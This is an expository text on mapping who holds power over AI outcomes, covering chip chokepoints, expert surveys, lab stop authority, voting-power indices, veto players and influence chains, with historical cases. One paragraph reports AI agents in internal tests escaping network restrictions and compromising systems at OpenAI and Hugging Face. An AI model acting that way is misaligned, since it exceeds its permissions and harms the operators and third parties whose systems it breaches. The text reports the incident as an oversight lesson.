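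Market share gives a first indication of where the chokepoints are. ASML has 100% of the market for extreme ultraviolet machines. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in mid-2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market is harder to estimate. In 2024, analysts at the bank Mizuho put it between 70% and 95%.

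These shares are easy to misuse. The supplier list in *Advanced AI Governance* gives Intel 62% of the market for graphics processors and Nvidia only 20%. Those figures make sense for all graphics chips, including the ones built into ordinary laptops, but an analyst who relied on them would rank Intel above Nvidia as a chokepoint for AI. Market share is also a poor measure of how easily customers can switch suppliers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) attributes Nvidia's position mainly to years of work on its software, not to better hardware. A customer with enough engineers can work around that advantage. Google, for example, trains its models on chips it designed. But TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips, and there are fewer alternatives further back in the supply chain.

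An actor that holds a chokepoint may not be free to use it. ASML needs an export licence to ship its most advanced machines, so the list of actors should include the Dutch government, itself under American pressure, as well as the company. Farrell and Newman note that states which use a hub as a weapon give others a reason to build a way around it. A chokepoint that is decisive over three years may therefore matter much less over fifteen.

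### Whom AI experts hold responsible

The largest recent comparison of types of actor in AI used a method like Hunter's, but with more people and anonymous answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For 24 kinds of AI risk, they rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on how responsible each type was for addressing the risk and how vulnerable it was to that risk. Experts rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163.

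General-purpose AI developers and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 for vulnerability and 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, typically scored 2 for vulnerability and received comparatively low responsibility ratings.

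That last result looks odd, because whoever controls scarce computing power can slow or stop a developer and should be a leading candidate. But the panel was rating responsibility, which the survey defined as a mixture of capability, obligation and causal influence, so an actor with great power and no clear duty could receive a middling score. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and who would be pivotal if they did. They also put data suppliers and computing suppliers in one category, although the experts' comments indicated that the two differ.

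The ratings are still useful for finding gaps in a list. If an analyst has listed no standards body or regulator, the panel's scores are a good reason to look again. The scores don't show which regulator matters, because the survey put parliaments, agencies and standards committees in the same category. They also don't help much with borderline cases. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the results met the study's test for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Responsibility ratings also showed more agreement at the extremes, and Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values, so more data would not remove it.

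The panel's composition matters for the same reason as Hunter's choice of judges. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at leading AI companies. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe. Most of the panelists study the decisions and few make them, so their ratings are better evidence of what specialists expect of each actor than of what happens inside a ministry or a laboratory.

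### Who can stop a frontier laboratory

"General-purpose AI developers" is too broad to act on, because an adviser needs to know who inside the company decides. Company documents are the obvious place to look, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to read them. It defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use that capacity.

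They want every company that builds or uses AI systems to say who inside can stop a training run or a release, who outside checks the decision, and what that outsider can do if they disagree. They also ask what happens when AI helps build new systems faster than anyone can check them. A satisfactory answer includes the name of whoever owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else could measure, and a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested one can say so.

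This improves on the positional method because it requires proof that an office works. An analyst would look for the person who can halt a release, then for whoever can overrule or dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI committed to the same. Evaluators can use that access to find a problem and warn about it, but not to stop a release. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see, no laboratory had yet described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

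The documents could omit some powers and list others that go unused. A government with emergency powers or a cloud provider that can cut off service might be able to stop a training run even if no company's governance policy mentions it. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA, for example, had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Counting only the powers that people use would also be a mistake. Bank supervisors send letters and warnings far more often than orders, and the warnings work because banks know what could follow.

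Events at OpenAI show why an analyst should consider who has information as well as who has authority. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and compromised some of its own systems and some belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Until then, an executive with full authority to stop the tests would have had no reason to use it. This suggests that whoever classifies incidents as minor or serious belongs on the list of actors. The case wasn't a non-decision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because there is no sign that anyone kept the issue off the agenda. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise want companies to record choices made well before a release, including which tests they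 run and which incidents they treat as minor.

Their paper relies on definitions, theory and analogies with other industries, and has no data from inside any laboratory. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. The paper's questions are a good guide to what an analyst should ask, but the claim that no outsider can stop a laboratory is based on what companies have chosen to publish.

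### What simulation games add

Games let an analyst watch people make choices that nobody has yet faced. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise about a race to build very advanced AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, and each team secretly commits to its actions before a facilitator works out what happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

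The facilitators concluded that a few companies, and the states that directly govern them, have far more power to steer AI than anyone else. They also thought that few actors have both sufficient resources and an understanding of the risks, and that these actors can do unusual amounts of harm or good. These actors can raise the risk by racing ahead, or lower it by sharing safety research and getting others to coordinate.

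Several patterns in the games help show who should be on the list. In most games, the companies advanced faster than governments could plan for or regulate. When rivals cooperated, it was usually because a government had imposed it by nationalising the companies or partnering with them. Disruptions to the chip supply caused instability and slowed AI development but did not stop it, so in the games, at least, control of the supply changed the timing more than the eventual result.

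The most direct evidence about other candidates is in a footnote about early, less structured versions of the exercise, in which the designers experimented with additional teams. Actors that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few actions available and tended not to affect the outcome much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this is part of the reason a game with so few players can still produce plausible stories.

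This finding is weaker than it looks. The designers decided what each kind of team could do, so a civil society group given few actions will have little effect in the game, whatever its real influence. The same people designed the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons, and they completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. In the finding's favor, at least 39 of the games included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

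Games are best at revealing moves the analyst had not considered and how those moves interact. They cannot measure how much power each actor has. If a player tries to involve a court or pension fund that nobody had included, the analyst has found a possible actor that an organisation chart would not have shown.

### People who are affected but have little power

All of these methods tend to favour people who are already powerful. Insiders name other insiders, documents describe official roles, and the games include governments and large companies. Advisers, money and research then go to the people identified, which may make them more powerful still. The methods also leave out the people who would bear the harm. The Delphi study shows this gap, because the actors judged most vulnerable are also among those judged least responsible.

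One answer is that the list is supposed to record influence, not worth. Calling a group pivotal when it cannot change the outcome would mislead the adviser and might suggest that victims should have protected themselves. Some of the Delphi experts made a similar point, and one warned that assigning responsibility to affected people could add to the harm "by misplacing accountability".

That answer works for forecasting, but it assumes that today's weak groups will stay weak. *Advanced AI Governance* mentions the activists who helped bring about a de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in Europe in the late 1990s. A list of actors compiled a few years earlier from offices and industry reputations would probably have included seed companies, agriculture ministries and the European Commission, but might easily have left out the campaigners. For each affected group, the analyst should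 ask what could give it influence, such as a lawsuit, a strike, a consumer boycott or a scandal that wins it press support.

Affected groups also know things that powerful actors do not. A driver who uses a wheelchair can point out that the approved plug is too heavy to lift, which might never occur to the committee. Leaving such people out can distort the choice of outcome, and every later estimate depends on that choice. It therefore makes sense to keep a separate register of affected groups, consult them when choosing the outcome, and move a group to the list of candidates once it gains a way to influence the decision. Broad categories are not enough for this register. One expert on the Delphi panel asked for a new type of actor to cover someone refused a loan by a biased system, although the survey already had a category for affected people.

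### When to stop adding names

To keep the list from growing indefinitely, the analyst should add an actor only if they can name a lever the actor has, a decision in which the actor might use it before the chosen date, and a way that decision could affect the outcome. Maas's long catalogue in *Advanced AI Governance* is a good source of candidates to test.

The analyst can then drop any actor whose effect would be too small even on generous assumptions. In the invented case of Developer A, publishing the model raised the chance of harm by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose an adviser decides that an effect below 0.2 points does not justify a meeting. A conference organiser with at most a 10% chance of persuading the firm to hold back could lower the risk by at most 0.12 points, so the adviser drops the organiser. A cloud provider with a 50% chance could lower it by 0.6 points, so the adviser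 keeps the provider on the list. Actors who could matter only by acting together should be tested as a group, because testing them individually would remove every member of a possible agreement.

An analyst can estimate how many important names are still missing with a technique that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the positional method gives 20 names that pass the test, the reputational method gives 15, and 12 names are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, and the analyst already has 23 of them. If only 5 names were on both lists, the estimate would be 60 and the analyst would have found 30, so it would be too early to stop.

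The calculation assumes that the two methods find people independently, but both tend to find prominent people, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An analyst should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum and use at least one method that does not depend on prominence, such as tracing the supply chain or searching for dropped proposals. It is reasonable to stop when few names are missing by this estimate and two further searches of different kinds have added nobody who passes the test.

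The list also needs a review date. Maas's 2023 catalogue includes a line for still-unknown future laboratories, and an analyst's list should have one too. A new company with a comparable model, a change of government or a newly organised group of affected people justifies reopening the list before that date.

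## Measuring power under formal voting rules

When a body decides by vote, an analyst can calculate how often each member would be pivotal in the voting sense, meaning that their vote would decide the result. A power index expresses this as a number for each member, based only on the voting rule and the number of votes each one holds.

More votes do not always bring more power. In the early Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power (Numbers and Shapes, *Voting power*).

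### Two ways of counting

Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published the first of the two standard indices in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. The index is based on Shapley's method for dividing joint results among participants. To calculate the Shapley–Shubik index, the analyst lists every order in which the voters could join the supporters of a proposal. In each order, the pivotal voter is the one whose votes bring the total up to the number required. A voter's index is the share of orders in which that voter is pivotal.

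Suppose three people own a company that makes car chargers, with 50, 49 and 1 of its 100 shares, and a motion needs 51. The owners can add their votes in six possible orders. The largest owner is pivotal in the four orders where she does not come first. When she comes first, the next owner is pivotal, so the other two are pivotal once each. The indices are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the owner with one share has as much voting power as the owner with 49.

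The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the Banzhaf index in 1965, although Lionel Penrose had published the same idea in 1946. It ignores the order in which voters join a coalition. The analyst lists every winning coalition, meaning every combination of voters large enough to win, and marks as decisive each member who could make the coalition lose by leaving. A voter's index is the number of coalitions in which that voter is decisive, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters. The charger company has three winning coalitions. The largest owner is decisive in all three and the other two owners in one each, so the indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

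Shapley and Shubik treated every order of voters as equally likely, while Banzhaf treated every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. Neither assumption describes how a real committee votes. The indices are meant for comparing rules before anyone knows what will come to a vote.

### The Security Council in 1946

In 1946, the United Nations Security Council had five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) and six elected ones. A resolution on anything other than procedure needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members.

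An elected member is pivotal only when it comes seventh in the order, after all five permanent members and one of the other five elected members. The first six members can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders and the last four in 4! = 24. An elected member is therefore pivotal in 5 × 720 × 24 = 86,400 of the 11! = 39,916,800 possible orders, which gives an index of 0.002. The six elected members together have 0.013, and the permanent members share the rest equally, at 0.197 each. *La politique de l'amendement des articles 23 et 27 de la charte* (Junn, 1972) reached the same figures and concluded that the elected members' supposed bargaining power was negligible.

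For the Banzhaf count, a winning coalition needs all five permanent members and at least two of the six elected ones. There are 15 ways to choose two elected members, 20 to choose three, 15 to choose four, 6 to choose five and 1 to choose all six, which makes 57 winning coalitions. A permanent member is decisive in all 57, while an elected member is decisive only in the 5 that include it and exactly one other elected member.

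| | Seven votes, including all five permanent members | Any seven votes of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index, permanent member | 0.197 | 0.091 |
| Shapley–Shubik index, elected member | 0.002 | 0.091 |
| Decisive coalitions, permanent member | 57 | 210 |
| Decisive coalitions, elected member | 5 | 210 |
| Winning coalitions, out of 2,048 combinations | 57 | 562 |

In the original 11-member UN Security Council, a permanent member had about 91 times the power of an elected one by the Shapley–Shubik index but only about 11 times by the Banzhaf index. The indices differ because Shapley–Shubik gives every size of coalition the same total weight, so large majorities, in which only a veto can still change the result, count for much more than they do in the Banzhaf index.

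With the veto, fewer than 3% of all possible combinations of Council votes can pass a resolution, compared with 27% under a plain seven-of-eleven rule (last row of the table). The veto therefore gives each permanent member a larger share of the power in a Council that is much less able to act. A permanent member that mostly wants the Council to act would cast the deciding vote more often without the veto (in 210 combinations of the others' votes rather than 57), but one that mostly wants to block action is far better off with the veto.

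The choice of index can also change whether a reform appears to increase or reduce an actor's power. In 1965 the UN Security Council grew to fifteen members, ten of them elected, and the threshold rose to nine votes. Many governments saw this as a victory for the smaller states, but Junn called it a step backwards because each elected member's Shapley–Shubik index fell from 0.00216 to 0.00187. By the Banzhaf index, however, each elected member's share rose from 5/315, or 0.0159, to 0.0165, according to Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*. Both changes are tiny, so an analyst should not rely on either one alone.

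How members apply a voting rule matters more than which index the analyst picks. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all permanent members, but since 1946 the Security Council has not counted a permanent member's abstention as a veto. When Felsenthal and Machover accounted for this in today's Council, a permanent member's Banzhaf index fell from 0.167 to 0.104 and an elected member's rose from 0.017 to 0.048. A permanent member's index was then about twice an elected member's, down from ten times, though a permanent member can still block anything by voting no. Their model assumes that permanent members are equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which they acknowledge is debatable.

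### Why the Baruch Plan turned on the veto

The Baruch Plan would have changed this voting rule for one subject. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. Once adequate controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

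The plan called for punishing anyone who broke the agreement, but the Charter allowed penalties only if all five permanent members agreed, so any one of them could block a punishment. Baruch said that the veto concerned him "only as it affects this particular problem". He wanted to remove it for a short list of offences, such as illegally possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and keep it for the Council's other decisions. He wanted punishment to be fast because he thought a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within a year.

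He did not specify what majority would replace unanimity. If the rule had been any seven votes of eleven, each permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index would have fallen from 0.197 to 0.091. The index would have fallen equally for the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union would have lost much more in practice. Blocking a penalty would have taken five members, and only Poland sided with the Soviet Union when the Commission voted on the plan in December. The Soviet Union would have gone from certain protection to almost none, while the United States could expect most of the Council to support it.

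The Soviet counterproposal, which Andrei Gromyko announced five days after Baruch's speech, kept the veto for all atomic matters. It also called for the destruction of existing bombs, all of them American at the time, within three months. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, some delegates also criticised Baruch's clause among themselves as "unrealistic".

Several prominent Americans, including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, thought the quarrel over the veto was beside the point. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), they argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway and the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by war. The terms for the control treaty in a 1946 press report, in Columbia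 Journalism School's *1946*, support this argument. They banned vetoes, but also provided that a grave violation might give rise to the Charter's right of self-defence, which needs no vote. The veto would still have mattered in smaller cases, for example if a permanent member wanted to shield an ally, but removing it would have added little to the existing threat against the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe also identify what they call a hidden American veto. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up very little, so Washington could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. An analyst who compared only the voting rules would have missed this advantage, because it came from the order of the steps.

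In December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Ten votes out of twelve would satisfy almost any voting rule, yet everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the proposed treaty would have had no purpose without the Soviet Union. The pivotal decision was therefore its choice whether to join, which no Commission vote could settle.

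Individuals shaped the dispute more than the voting rule would suggest. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch built, had relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, Baruch changed this partly out of vanity, because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. He then stressed the veto so heavily in public that he left himself little room to compromise. Stalin largely set Soviet atomic policy himself and gave his diplomats little freedom, so a list of office-holders at the Commission would have included Gromyko but omitted the main Soviet decision-maker.

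A different American delegate might also have failed to secure an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and the Soviet Union was doing much the same. Their account relies more on American sources, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. If they are right, Baruch largely determined which issue the talks broke down over but had little counterfactual effect on the outcome.

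### A blocking minority with one state missing

In the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU laws, most legislation passes if at least 15 of the 27 member states support it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. No single state has a veto over these laws. States with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. Without the four-state minimum, the three largest countries could together block any of these laws.

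France, Germany and Italy tested this rule in November 2023, when they jointly opposed binding obligations for foundation models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and preferred codes of conduct. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament still agreed on 8 December to include binding obligations, and for several weeks it was unclear whether all three governments would accept the result.

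Germany had about 18.8% of the EU's population in 2023, France 15.2% and Italy 13.1%. Their combined 47% was far more than a blocking minority needs, but a blocking minority also needs at least four states. Any fourth government could have completed it, even Malta's, with about 0.1% of the population. Abstaining would have been enough, because under this rule it has the same effect as voting against. An adviser who wanted to save or sink the law that January would therefore have gained more from meeting a hesitant small state than from another meeting in Berlin.

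No fourth state came forward. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text unanimously, and the Council formally adopted the law in May. Governments that expect to lose a vote in the Council often join the majority, so the unanimous vote does not show that nobody had seriously objected. Nor does it show that the three states had no influence. The December agreement reserved the heaviest obligations for the most capable models, and the prospect of a blocking minority may have helped bring that about.

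### Veto players

Power indices ignore voters' preferences, but the political scientist George Tsebelis took them into account in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some have this power under a constitution, such as a second chamber of parliament, and others have it because of politics, such as a party whose departure would bring down a coalition government. Tsebelis looked for changes that every veto player would prefer to the status quo. If there are none, policy stays as it is.

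Suppose a rule requires 20% of public chargers to accept the approved plug, and any change needs the agreement of both the transport minister and the environment minister. The transport minister would like 40% and the environment minister 70%, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to their own. The transport minister will accept anything between 20% and 60%. The environment minister will accept any increase, since even 100% is closer to 70% than 20% is. They can therefore agree on any figure between 20% and 60%.

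Adding a third minister who wants 50% changes nothing, because that minister would accept every figure the other two could agree on. If the third minister is instead a finance minister who wants 10%, no change is possible. A power index would give each of the three ministers one third in both cases, since each has a veto, but only the finance minister alters the outcome. An analyst should therefore compare what the veto players want before counting them. More veto players never make change easier, but an extra one makes it harder only if it would reject something the others would accept.

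In the example, the result also depends on who writes the proposal, even though the two vetoes stay the same. If the transport minister makes a single offer that the environment minister can only accept or reject, the result is 40%. If the environment minister makes the offer, the result is just under 60%. The governments that voted on the AI Act in February 2024 faced a similar choice to accept or reject, because the text was a package already agreed with the Parliament, and changing one part would have reopened the rest.

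Veto players can be hard to identify. A constitutional court may or may not strike down a law, and a large enough majority in parliament may be able to override a president's veto. The approach also requires the analyst to know what each player wants, and players have reasons to conceal it. Researchers have extended the power indices to account for preferences too. The Shapley–Owen value, which Godfrey applies to the Security Council, measures how likely each voter is to be pivotal given the voters' positions on a map of policy preferences, so its accuracy depends on how well the map reflects their actual positions.

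### When the losers do not accept the vote

All these methods assume that people carry out the result of a vote. That assumption can fail, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit board with six members controlled the company. On 17 November four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also on the board, and stated that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A majority of six requires four votes, so each of the four was decisive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat, and neither did the staff, so a power index would have given both zero.

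Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

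The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but its decision could last only if enough people stayed to run the company without him. Microsoft was unusually well placed to make leaving easy because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could offer the staff similar work. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but they apparently had no adequate plan for keeping the staff.

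The other side still had to negotiate with the four directors because nobody could overrule their formal authority. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four, kept his seat, Altman did not immediately regain his, and the new board commissioned an outside investigation. An analyst studying a similar board should count its votes and then ask, for each likely decision, who could make it unworkable by leaving, withholding money or refusing to cooperate, and how quickly.

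## Tracing influence that works through other actors

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its job offers helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this kind of influence second-order. To compare such an actor with one who decides directly, an analyst has to estimate how much the actor's influence is weakened because it depends on someone else's choice.

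### Two meanings of "second-order"

Students of technology were already using the term in another sense. *Second-order consequences* (Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp, 1969), a methodological essay on the impact of technology, uses "second-order consequence" to mean a consequence of a consequence. The book came out of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences project that also compared the space programme with the building of the railways, according to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*.

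The idea became central to technology assessment, a type of policy study that began in the United States in the late 1960s. Joseph Coates, who led the National Science Foundation's programme on the subject, defined it in 1976 as the systematic study of a technology's effects on society. The International Association for Impact Assessment's page *Technology Assessment* quotes his emphasis on consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed".

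Coates illustrated the idea with television, and Porter, in *Technology Assessment*, reproduces an adapted, six-order version of his chain. Television gives people entertainment at home, so they go out less, and neighbours get to know each other less well. They then find it harder to unite over common problems, families depend more on each other for their psychological needs, and some marriages fail under the strain. Coates also traced divorce to the car and the refrigerator, and Porter calls these analyses "semi-serious". If television fully accounted for the first effect, and each effect accounted for half of the change in the next, television would account for only about 3% of the change in the last.

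Second-order influence comes before a decision and helps explain why someone made it, while second-order effects come after it and help show what it achieved.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts how the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China in 2019. The pressure was second-order influence, since Washington worked through a decision that belonged to the Dutch government. The second-order effect was that Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch had not yet restricted, and found ways to make advanced chips on them.

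The two can overlap, because the Chinese firms' response was also a decision that Washington had indirectly influenced. This is not a problem if the analyst counts the response once, as a deduction from the effect of the ban. Leaving the response out would make the ban, and therefore the American pressure behind it, look more effective than it was.

### Multiplying along a chain

The analyst starts at the outcome and works backwards, writing down whose decision affects it, who could change that decision, and who could influence those people. For each link, the analyst estimates how much one actor's effort raises the chance that the next actor decides differently. Multiplying these estimates together, and then by the effect of the final decision, gives how much the actor furthest from the outcome affects it.

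In the invented weights-release case, a rule that binds both developers removes the full 4 percentage points of risk, and restraint by Developer A alone removes 1.2. A ministry adviser who raises the chance of the rule by 5 percentage points reduces expected risk by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. A company adviser with a 10% chance of persuading Developer A reduces it by 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 points, and would need a chance of about 17% to match the ministry adviser.

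People often mistakenly multiply the chance that something happens instead of the change in that chance. If the rule had a 30% chance before the adviser's meeting and a 35% chance after it, the value of that link is 0.05, and using 0.35 would give the adviser seven times too much credit. Replaceability also matters at every link. If there was a 50% chance that another expert would have made the same argument to the same minister, the adviser's contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

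An analyst who corrects one chain should make the same correction to the others. If a third firm abroad halves the effect of the rule, as in the earlier example, it also halves the value of Developer A's restraint. The adviser at the ministry is then worth 0.1 points, and the adviser at the company is worth 0.06 instead of 0.12. Correcting only the ministry's chain would wrongly rank the company's adviser higher.

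An analyst tracing the chain upstream can reasonably stop when the next actor's effect, multiplied through the chain, is smaller than the error in the estimate it would be added to. Suppose the adviser's 5 points could plausibly be anything from 2 to 10, which puts the adviser's effect between 0.08 and 0.4. A researcher whose paper has a 10% chance of making the difference to the adviser's success has an effect of about 0.02. That is much smaller than the uncertainty about the adviser, so adding the researcher wouldn't improve the analysis.

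Errors also grow along a chain. If each of four links could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If the analyst is optimistic about every link, the product could be sixteen times too high. Some of this uncertainty disappears when the analyst only wants to rank people. Two advisers working on the same rule share the uncertainty about its effect, so comparing them depends only on the links that differ.

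The stopping rule can mislead when one person's work contributes to many chains. A researcher who adds 0.02 points to each of twenty decisions adds 0.4 in total, more than either adviser. Dafoe's case for training experts instead of drafting plans for one foreseen decision fits this pattern. An analyst who drops the researcher from one chain should check how many other chains the same work could affect.

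### Networks and double counting

Chains often join, split and run back on themselves. For these cases there is a formula that adds up every path at once:

T = (I − W)⁻¹ d

The column d lists each actor's direct effect on the outcome, in points. W is a square table whose entry wᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is how much actor i's effort changes the chance that actor j acts. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the superscript −1 means the matrix inverse. T lists each actor's total effect.

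The formula comes from a simple assumption: an actor's total effect is its direct effect plus its influence on every other actor multiplied by their total effects. In symbols, T = d + WT, and solving for T gives the formula. Written out as a sum, it is

T = d + Wd + W²d + W³d + …

Here d is first-order influence, Wd is second-order influence, and W²d is influence that passes through two other actors. The economist Wassily Leontief used the same algebra to calculate how much steel and coal an economy needs to produce its final goods, including the coal used to make the steel.

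The sum converges to a finite value only if the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If W has no negative entries, it is enough that every row adds up to less than 1. The sum always converges for a network without loops, because every path eventually ends. When the spectral radius is 1 or more, a spreadsheet may still return a meaningless answer, sometimes a negative one.

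In the weights-release case, suppose the government can pass the rule, which is worth 4 points, and also has a 0.3 chance of informally persuading Developer A, which is worth 1.2. The formula gives the government 4 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 4.36 points, although there are only 4 points to remove. The rule already stops Developer A from publishing, so adding the value of persuading the firm counts the same prevented harm twice.

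The correct method is to list the possible outcomes and work out the effect of each. The government either passes the rule, which removes 4 points, or fails and falls back on persuasion, which removes 0.36 points on average.

| Government's chance of passing the rule | Total from the formula | Total from listing the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 4.36 | 4.00 |

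The error also affects estimates for actors further upstream. The formula values the adviser who raises the chance of the rule by 5 points at 0.05 × 4.36 = 0.218. But if the government would have tried persuasion anyway, the rule adds only 4 − 0.36 = 3.64 points, and the adviser is worth 0.182. The formula treats the informal channel as raising the adviser's value, when the channel actually lowers it.

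Loops make the problem worse. Suppose Developer A also lobbies the government, with a weight of 0.2. The formula then gives the government 4.64 points, because it includes the government influencing the firm, which influences the government, and so on. Some of this feedback may be real, since governments respond to firms they have tried to persuade. But decisions happen in order, and a government that has passed the rule cannot pass it again. It is usually safer to list the decisions in chronological order, with the government in March and the government in June as separate entries, and follow each possible sequence.

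The formula is still useful for searching a large network, because it can show that an obscure actor has several routes to the outcome. The analyst can then list the cases for the few actors who score highest. Ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 combinations. A computer can check these easily, but somebody still has to estimate the outcome in each.

### Szilard and the Einstein letter

*Advanced AI Governance* lists Leo Szilard's warning about nuclear weapons among the historical successes of early action. His best-known step was a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter is a good test of the method because historians know who made the decision at almost every link in the chain of influence.

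Szilard had no access to Roosevelt. In July 1939 he and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited Einstein on Long Island to ask him to warn Belgium that Germany might try to buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian royal family. The plan changed after Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president who offered to carry a letter to him. A list of officials responsible for physics or weapons would not have included Sachs.

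The letter, dated 2 August, warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. It asked for contact between the administration and the physicists, and for faster experiments. War broke out before Sachs could deliver it to Roosevelt on 11 October. Roosevelt asked for action, and an Advisory Committee on Uranium met ten days later under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee agreed to spend $6,000 on materials for the experiments that Szilard and Enrico Fermi were planning at Columbia University.

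Progress then stalled. The $6,000 took months to arrive, and Einstein signed another letter in March 1940 urging faster work. In June Vannevar Bush's new National Defense Research Committee took over the uranium work, but a year later Bush and his deputy, James Conant, still doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war.

British findings changed their minds. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Their figure was too low, but it showed that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons. The MAUD Committee, which the British government set up to examine the idea, concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would be enough and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

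Briggs received the British papers and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD Committee, discovered this when he visited the United States in August 1941, and spent the trip urging American physicists to act. On 9 October Bush took the British conclusions to Roosevelt, who approved a much larger effort. The army took over construction in 1942.

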